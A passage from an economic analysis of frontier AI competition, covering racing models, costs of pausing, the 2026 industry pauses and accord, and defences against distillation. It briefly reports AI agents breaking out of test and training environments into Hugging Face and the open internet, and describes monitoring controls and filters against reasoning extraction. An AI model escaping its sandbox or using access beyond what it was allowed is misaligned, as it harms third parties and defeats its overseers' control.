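Firms in this model pay nothing to develop AI, so the model leaves out C and k, the whole basis of the free-riding argument.

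A simple way to add C is to assume that each firm spends a share of its profit on development. Suppose that share is 30 percent when both firms race and 15 percent when they pace. At a hazard of 0.02, the value of racing falls from 14.3 to 10.0, and the value of pacing falls from 12.5 to 10.6. The firms now do better by pacing, and the hazard at which they are indifferent between the two drops from 0.03 to about 0.016. High costs can therefore favour restraint even when the danger is fairly low.

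But this only works if slowing down saves money, because a cost that a developer can't avoid has no effect on its choice, however large it is. If long contracts fix the bill at 30 percent of profit either way, racing is worth 10.0 and pacing 8.75, so the firms go back to racing.

Adding k would be harder, because cheap imitation could either encourage or discourage restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, so a firm that breaks away and keeps racing never loses its lead. If a follower could catch up quickly for a fraction of the cost, breaking away would earn less and pacing would be easier to sustain. However, a leader that slows down alone keeps the world safe only until its rival overtakes it. Cheap imitation would shorten that period, making it less worthwhile to slow down alone.

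k also covers only the cost of catching up. Once two firms are level, whichever takes the next step has to pay the full C for it, so both might wait for the other even if there were no danger. On balance, I would expect avoidable costs and a low k to widen the range in which pacing can last, but nobody can read that off the existing model, and committed spending could cancel much of the effect.

### Whether firms can see each other slow down

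Pacing depends on each firm noticing if the other speeds up. In the middle region, a simple arrangement works in which both firms pace until one starts racing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh test this arrangement by assuming that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a fixed time after building it. During that time, a firm can race in secret and build a lead.

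Pacing can survive more secrecy when the hazard is further above the lower cutoff. With the same numbers, pacing holds at a hazard of 0.04 even if models stay hidden for 4.8 years, but at 0.031 it breaks down once they stay hidden for more than about five months. Firms that only slightly prefer pacing need to see each other's internal work almost immediately to sustain it.

This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information, because the timing differs. Teams in their model can't respond to what they learn, so information only shows them how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to make their restraint depend on each other's.

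More information doesn't always help, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can't start again once they stop. Developing new technology is dangerous in this model, but selling existing products is safe. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at or before the point where each would be content to stop if the other did. If the news is delayed, each firm would rather stop only after confirming that its rival has. With a long enough delay, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

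A firm that wants its rival to stop first is free riding on the rival's restraint. Frontier development continues while each firm waits for the other to stop. Free riding has the opposite effect in the waiting game over development costs, where development stalls because each firm wants the other to go first.

The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* models a race in which each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In between, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can do harm in this middle range because it makes waiting for proof a better option than stopping unconditionally. Once detection is fast enough, immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again.

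### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what makes competing laboratories move faster than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, which makes every later stage less dangerous, and the rest serves customers.

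Two forces push the three laboratories to go faster. First, they are competing for commercial leadership, and each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds of winning. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Second, a disaster at one laboratory ruins all three, but each counts only the damage to itself, so it ignores two-thirds of the hazard its speed creates.

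Gan expresses both forces as a hurdle, the reduction in hazard a laboratory requires before it will delay another month. Under a common rule, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which covers only the cost of receiving profits later. For a racing laboratory it is 8.3 percent, because the hazard it ignores adds 0.5 percentage points and the contest adds 7.5.

| Forces at work | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
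|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets one research share for all three laboratories and maximises their joint payoff. It still leaves out harm to the public.

In the table, the share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after the laboratories count all the hazard they create. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories first count all the hazard, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65 percent. The order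 matters because a laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to anything it gains from speed, so the two forces multiply each other.

One of Gan's results bears on free riding. If all three laboratories published their findings on capabilities immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead by moving faster, and each would bear the full hazard its work created, because its research would advance the whole group. A delay before publication would give the discoverer a head start and restore part of the contest.

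Instant sharing is the extreme case of cheap imitation, since k is close to zero and there is no lead. The free-riding argument predicts slower progress in that case because nobody could recover C, the cost of research. Gan's model also predicts slower progress, but its laboratories have no research costs. They slow down because speed no longer benefits them and they face all of the danger it creates.

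### What the 18 and 69 months rest on

Gan's numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The other forces in the model can't explain such a high share, so the contest had to account for most of it, and the finding that the contest dominates partly follows from that assumption.

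The results change a lot with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65 to 44 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, no contest strength reproduces the assumed research share, because discounting and the ignored hazard already push the laboratories past it. The method also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In the original scenario, making the contest half as sensitive to timing cuts research from 50 to 8 percent of computing and lengthens the takeoff to 29 months.

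The 69 months also depend on the assumption that laboratories can nearly stop capability research without hurting their business. Their payoffs exclude revenue from customers, and each laboratory must choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. Real developers need better models to hold on to revenue, which would push them to go faster, although they could also earn money by moving computing from research to customers. When Gan limits the common rule to a delay of at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, still well below 75 percent. This seems a more realistic guide to what a rule could achieve.

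### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) extends the older models by giving firms limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. The laboratories in Gan's model also race harder as their number grows. They put 11 percent of their computing into racing when there are two, and 95 percent, the maximum, when there are four.

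Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of earning the winner $10 billion and a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $20 billion. Even a firm certain to win would expect to lose $2 billion. A firm that drops out while its rival continues still faces the disaster and expects to lose $8 billion, but staying in with an even chance of winning reduces its expected loss to $5 billion. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if neither did.

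When each firm gets more money or computing, AGI always arrives sooner, but disaster becomes less likely on one side of the same cutoff and more likely on the other. The UChicago Harris article says that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can spend more on both speed and safety. This complicates any claim that expensive development is good for safety, since a developer short of money may cut its safety work first.

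*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms invest at an expected loss. Its results apply to races with a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who arrives later. Today's AI market is different because followers catch up within months and many find customers. That could change if one developer used AI to speed up its research so much that nobody else could catch up.

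Whether danger restrains a developer depends on how much of the danger it can remove by itself and how good its position is if it stops. This explains the apparent conflict between these results and Fudenberg and Koh's finding that a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing. In their paper, the leader can make both firms safe for a while by slowing down, and it keeps earning money from the models it already has. In the example with the $10 billion prize, a firm that drops out earns nothing and does not reduce the danger.

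### How people played a race game

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play companies developing a technology. The game follows the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development costs more and takes longer, while unsafe development risks a setback for the developer. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

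In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

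The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The researchers set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs of players.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices, from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
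| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely in the 90 percent version than in the 60 percent version, and that people's attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They later added a 10 percent version, in which people chose Unsafe significantly more often than in either of the other two.

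The scoring may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 units each. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a Safe opponent wins by half a step and gets 110.4 units if no setback occurs. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one Unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 percent risk, so that player can expect about 99 units, still far more than the 59 from always choosing Safe.

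When the researchers looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people responded to their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just chosen it. The effect was weaker in the model they had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore arise because some pairs chose Unsafe more often throughout.

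The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect was significant only when the analysis also included each player's first choice. In the simpler analyses, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people match a rival's risk-taking, but only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

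The experiment also differs from the decisions AI developers face. The players had little money at stake, and each pair earned more per round when both chose Unsafe than when both chose Safe. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would slow down together to avoid a shared disaster, which is what makes restraint worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

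## What it costs one developer to hold back

When AI companies talk about slowing down, they can mean waiting to sell a finished model, no longer training new ones, moving computing power from capability research to safety, or giving up trying to lead.

| Act | What stops | What carries on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Sales of the new model | Research, and use of the model inside the company | Months alone on the market |
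| Pausing training | Work on the next model | Sales of existing models | A later successor and idle chips |
| Moving computing to safety | Some capability research | Everything else | Slower progress |
| Leaving the frontier | Attempts to be first | Following, or selling other firms' models | The profits of leading |

A developer that delays a release can keep using the model for its own research, so its development may not slow down at all. Pausing training doesn't affect customers at first, but it delays the next model. Starting a training run later can also save money because chips and methods improve, whereas holding back a finished model saves nothing on development.

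The cost of leaving the frontier depends on what the company does next. In the earlier two-firm example with a six-month lead, the pioneer makes $2.6 billion and the follower $1.6 billion, so moving from first to second place costs $1 billion, as long as another company takes the lead. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon have both said they are comfortable with others leading, as Siegler notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026). Both companies still build their own models, and they share in the leaders' success because they own large stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

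### The price of a month's delay

In that example, the pioneer spends $10 billion on development. It earns $1.5 billion a month while it is alone and $0.3 billion a month once its rival arrives, and the generation sells for 18 months. Suppose the pioneer has finished its model but holds it back for a month to fix a safety problem. If the rival will release on a fixed date, the pioneer gets five months alone instead of six:

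payoff = (1.5 × 5) + (0.3 × 12) − 10 = $1.1 billion

The delay costs it $1.5 billion, more than half its profit. A second month would leave it with a loss of $0.4 billion.

If the rival has to study the pioneer's model first, and the generation also ends a month later, the pioneer loses only a month's interest, or about $0.1 billion at 10 percent a year. Other cases fall in between.

| Effect of the pioneer's one-month delay | Pioneer's loss |
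|---|---|
| Rival's release and end of generation stay the same | $1.5 billion |
| Rival slips by half a month, end stays the same | $0.9 billion |
| Rival slips by a month, end stays the same | $0.3 billion |
| Rival's release and end of generation both slip by a month | about $0.1 billion |

How much a developer loses by holding back depends mainly on how independent its followers are. A delay slows a follower only if that follower was waiting to learn something from the new model. A follower can save a great deal of money by copying discoveries from earlier generations and still be independent, because it already has those discoveries.

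One independent rival is enough to make a delay expensive. If four followers are waiting for the pioneer's model but a fifth company is due to release in six months regardless, a delay costs the pioneer the full $1.5 billion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop their models in parallel, so a delay would probably cost each of them an amount near the top of the table. A company that relies on a leader's answers for its post-training might be delayed by a few weeks, but it would still have done its pre-training beforehand.

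Moving computing power from capability work to safety also causes a delay, though a less visible one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of progress. On that assumption, a developer that moves a tenth of its computing power for capability work to safety slows down by about 5 percent. A twelve-month project then finishes about three weeks late, which would cost the pioneer in the example roughly $1 billion if its rival's date is fixed.

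### How long a leader could stop

Gan argues that a leader six months ahead could halt for more than six months before anyone draws level. The six months is the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. Gan's paper is about countries, but the reasoning applies to companies too.

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the follower gets closer.

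Suppose the leader gains one point of capability a month and the follower keeps pace six points behind. The follower's own research gives it 0.2 points a month, and diffusion gives it the other 0.8. If the leader halts, the follower closes the first three points in under four months. But by then diffusion has halved, and the last three points take more than eight months. The total is about 12 months, twice the calendar lag:

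catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month (0.8 ÷ 6, or about 13 percent), and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops (0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4). If the follower had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In this example, it would stay in first place as long as it advanced by at least 0.2 points a month, the speed of the follower's own research. At half its old speed, its lead would shrink from six points towards 2.25.

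Gan's main scenario also assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both based on judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan calculated that diffusion would have to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to match those two figures, but nobody has measured that share. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months, less than the calendar lag, because research keeps speeding up as computing power grows.

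Catch-up time is therefore most reassuring for a leader whose followers depend heavily on that leader. It offers little reassurance to Anthropic or OpenAI, which have rivals at about the same level. It also overstates how long a company can stop without losing money, because customers may start to leave when the lead has only halved.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that slows only the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high raises that to 97 percent, because it takes effect late, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up despite having done far less safety work. A 12-month halt at the start, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance to 29 percent.

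### The call to slow down together

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as the two reasons for developing capabilities more slowly. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

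Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that others could check whether the developers keep their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. He also said that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

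Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported the proposal, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Altman also promised to bring in evaluators. He had already talked to his staff about a joint pause, as Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

Others were less keen. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread AI's benefits faster, and warned against letting a handful of firms control it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused American companies of fearmongering. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

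A chief executive risks little by supporting a joint slowdown, because the promise takes effect only if rivals slow down too. Anthropic's prospectus was more revealing. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company tells investors that it will take in evaluators but won't slow frontier development alone. On his reading, Anthropic also puts AI that improves AI at the core of its business plan and warns that without such AI it will lose to its rivals. Amodei had just given that kind of AI as a reason to slow down.

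A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, so this one may exaggerate the danger of falling behind. But its position makes commercial sense if rivals won't wait. Anthropic would lose months of its lead if it slowed down alone, but could keep the lead if its rivals slowed down too.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for an agreement. On August 7 it said it was pausing work on its next model, Astra, and couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). The company explained more fully on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. On September 25 it announced a second pause.

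| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Main announcement | August 18 | September 25 |
| Reason | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | An agent reached the internet from a closed training environment on September 20 |
| Scope | Some reinforcement learning | Training, evaluation and tool use of the newest models |
| Length | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) gives the scope and length of the first pause, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the dates of the second. Condon puts the first pause in July, so some work may have stopped before OpenAI announced the pause.

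Neither pause took existing products off the market. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that the second pause covered only internal development and that ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running. It also reports that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more safety measures.

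OpenAI delayed releases as well. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model within days. On September 28, it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

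Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training after its models broke out of test environments, 北京商报 reports.

### What the pauses cost

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what OpenAI lost by pausing, in sales or in wasted computing. But OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $1.5 billion over the 11 days of the second pause. If about half of that went to research and development, as in 2025, the second pause wasted at most around $0.8 billion of computing, even if every research chip sat idle.

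The real figure was probably much lower, because the pause covered only the newest models and OpenAI could use the chips for other work. Earlier that month it had been so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. When computing power is that scarce, a pause can free chips for paying customers. But the ceiling excludes the money already spent on the abandoned training run and any sales OpenAI lost because its later models arrived late.

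Lost sales would be hard to detect even with access to OpenAI's accounts, because a pause in training affects revenue only months later and demand was growing fast throughout 2026. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to customers' dislike of several new Claude models and to the strength of Astra, so the slowdown may not be a cost of caution. If he is right, it is some evidence of the cost of falling behind for a few months. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half that quarter, so the cost was slower growth rather than a mass loss of customers.

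Siegler also lists less flattering explanations for the industry's pauses in August. The leading companies might want to keep newcomers out, control their spending before selling shares, or cope with a shortage of computing. Any of these would mean that OpenAI gave up less for safety than it appeared to. But they don't explain the later decisions very well, because abandoning a training run wastes money already spent, and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra gave competitors time to catch up.

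### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems
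- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They didn't agree to limit their training, delay any release or spend a minimum amount on safety research. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

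Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories left room for the commitments to become law later. Amodei told reporters afterwards that how to deal with the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

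Auditors and board committees cost little next to a training run, and all the signatories have to pay for them, so the accord shouldn't put any of them far behind the others. It also doesn't change when a rival releases its model, so a signatory that held back a model on September 30 would have lost as much as it would have the day before.

The accord could still make restraint easier in future, because companies are more willing to slow down together when each can see what the others are doing. Trump predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). But the auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals won't learn from the reports whether anyone has slowed down unless companies share them.

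### Who benefits from safety research

Safety research, like inventing safety tests, can be a pioneer cost because rivals can use a published method without paying for the work behind it.

Suppose a safety project costs $300 million and, once published, saves each of three developers $150 million in expected losses from accidents. Together they would save $450 million, so the project is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone loses a net $150 million, so each would rather let another do it.

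A rival that copies a developer's safety method saves money but also becomes less likely to cause a disaster that hurts everyone, whereas a rival that copies a training method becomes a stronger competitor. In Gan's scenario, two countries that pause together for a year face 22 percent less risk if the follower matches the leader's safety research. A developer that fears its rivals' accidents therefore has a selfish reason to give safety methods away, but sharing them helps make the research worthwhile for the developer only if rivals use them.

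The usual reply is that safety attracts enough customers to cover its cost. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's focus on safety helped it win large companies as customers, because many of the steps it took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control. In the example, $200 million of profit from extra sales would turn the developer's $150 million loss into a $50 million gain.

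That reply is convincing for safety work that customers can notice, such as stopping an agent from deleting files. It is weaker for work to prevent rare disasters, because customers may never see the benefit and have little reason to pay extra for it. Fortune's account also doesn't separate the effect of safety from the other reasons businesses chose Claude.

Amodei wants developers to compete on safety, in what he calls a race to the top. That works only if rivals adopt the best practices, and once they do, the first developer no longer stands out to customers. If imitation cut the extra profit in the example from $200 million to $100 million, the project would lose money again, even though the whole industry had become safer.

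Lighter regulation is an even weaker reward for any one company. The accord helped keep the United States on a path of self-regulation, according to Duball, but self-regulation benefits a developer that spent little on safety as much as one that spent a lot.

A developer keeps much more of the benefit of preventing its own accidents. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Duball also cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, while executives pushed for faster testing. If better checks would have prevented the break-in, OpenAI might have avoided the lawsuit and had less reason to pause in August.

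## Ways to repay or share a pioneer's costs

A developer can lose money on research that leaves the industry as a whole better off. Governments, companies and researchers have suggested several ways to repay such a developer or share the cost. The main considerations for each are who pays, whether it gives developers more reason to race, and which quantity it changes: the development cost C, the fraction k of C that a follower must spend, the lead L, or the monthly profit M that a pioneer earns while alone in the market.

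| Proposal | Who pays | What it changes | Motive to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against copying | Followers and customers | Raises k or L | Stronger |
| Paid copying | Firms that buy the right to copy | Repays part of C but shortens L | Stronger if only the winner collects |
| Grants | Taxpayers | Lower the developer's share of C | Depends on the terms |
| Prizes | Taxpayers or donors | Add to the winner's profit | Stronger, unless many can win |
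| Purchase commitments | Governments or donors | Raise M, and followers' profits too | Little change if followers can sell too |
| Joint development | The members | Splits C and removes L between members | Weaker inside the group |
| Small research models | The pioneer | May lower k | Slightly weaker |

### Why protection also raises the prize

The table applies two kinds of protection to the two-firm example, with its $10 billion development cost and 18-month selling life.

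| Protection | Pioneer's payoff | Follower's payoff | Gain from being first instead of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0.2, L = 4.5) | $0.8 billion | $2.05 billion | −$1.25 billion |
| Dearer copying (k = 0.35) | $0.8 billion | $0.55 billion | +$0.25 billion |
| Longer lead (L = 6) | $2.6 billion | $1.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Both | $2.6 billion | $0.1 billion | +$2.5 billion |

Making copying more expensive costs the follower $1.5 billion, enough to turn a waiting game into a race, but it doesn't by itself pay the pioneer anything. The pioneer gains only if the extra cost delays the follower or keeps it out, which here requires k above about 0.4.

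A longer lead repays the pioneer, but rivals will spend some of that money trying to win the lead themselves. In principle, a lead between 3.8 and 5.3 months is safe because going first is profitable but following is still more profitable, though nobody knows k or L well enough to aim for that range.

### What existing law protects

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, and can close an account or sue if a customer does. These remedies work against a company with a known name and assets within reach of the court, but work badly against resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so laboratories there buy access through proxy services. Anthropic found one such service that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

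Copyright helps even less. American law protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so nobody owns the copyright in an answer that a model wrote by itself. Copyright also covers an answer's wording, but a follower wants the ability to produce similar answers. Developers who argue in court that training on other people's books is fair use would also struggle to argue that training on a model's answers is theft, and they have a stronger complaint about the fake accounts.

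Trade-secret law, which protects weights and unpublished methods, makes the same distinction. It permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for Data Innovation, concludes that trade-secret and computer-fraud law are probably not enough against coordinated, state-backed copying.

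### Blocking the copiers

Technical barriers may have done more than the law to limit distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent.

According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, distillers mainly want the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. Editing Claude's record of a conversation can expose this hidden reasoning, so Anthropic prevents recently created accounts from doing so on its newest models. A two-stage filter blocks other attempts to extract the reasoning, and it wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying and charges them even for blocked requests.

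Giving a follower 90 percent less data doesn't make following a pioneer ten times as expensive. In Anthropic's own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of a set of programming problems, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8 percent. Although the student could presumably have solved some of those problems without training on Claude's output, the gap suggests that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective but not useless.

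Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At Opus 5.5's output price, a trillion tokens would bring in about $20 million, so even five trillion would bring in less than 1 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. The volume is more surprising, because Alibaba's alleged campaign would have produced only about 58 billion tokens at 2,000 per exchange. Either the exchanges were much longer or the copying was much wider than the earlier accusations implied. Anthropic now also accuses Zhipu, another name for Z.ai, of distillation. This weakens the earlier case that Z.ai caught up without distilling American models.

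One company's barriers may send distillers to another company's model. Anthropic has asked other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, but a developer that doesn't keeps the distillers as paying customers. Competitors could at least warn each other about fraudulent accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that they share little information because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows, and calls for official guidance like the 2014 statement that cleared the sharing of cybersecurity information.

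### What Washington has done and what it has proposed

Congress had not passed the main bill against distillation by mid-November 2026, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

| Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 | Law | Allows sanctions for serious trade-secret theft |
| Entity List | Existing power, not used against distillation by mid-October | Restricts American exports to named companies |
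| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Policy since April | Promises warnings and advice to developers |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill, through a House committee | Would name copiers and allow sanctions |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Bill | Would produce voluntary standards |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Bill | Would let developers share warnings |
| Bans on Chinese models in federal systems | Bills | Would cut some of the followers' sales |

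The Model Theft Act has advanced furthest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a research institute that had already suggested using the 2022 law. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that sell them access, according to Just Security. Officials would publish the names and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also choose whether to freeze their assets, which leaves room to negotiate.

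The Center for Data Innovation objects that the bill defines the offence too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. A developer might then be able to widen the offence by rewriting its own terms.

Being on the Entity List may not stop a follower. Z.ai was already on it, for reasons other than distillation, when it released the strongest open-weight models of mid-2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no companies listed for distillation as of October 15. The bans on federal use would cover both Chinese models and software built on them, so they could also cost American companies sales.

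Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, applies the free-riding argument to countries. He told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China chooses to stay six to twelve months behind, copies for 5 to 10 percent of the spending, and could surge ahead once the American market falters. His figures would put k at or below the bottom of the rough range of 0.1 to 0.5. But low spending is weak evidence that China chooses to stay behind, since its developers are short of chips. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describe heavy state support for Chinese developers, which suggests that China isn't waiting for others to pay.

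The other sponsor, George Whitesides, says each month that the United States keeps its progress from China is a month for building safeguards. Hansen makes a similar argument. Keeping distillers out may well ease the pressure from followers, but it does nothing to slow OpenAI, Anthropic and Google relative to each other, and none of the bills described here requires them to spend the extra months on safety. Anthropic wants more than barriers to distillation. In July it called for tighter export controls to extend the American lead, Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Chip controls raise a follower's costs even for research it does entirely on its own.

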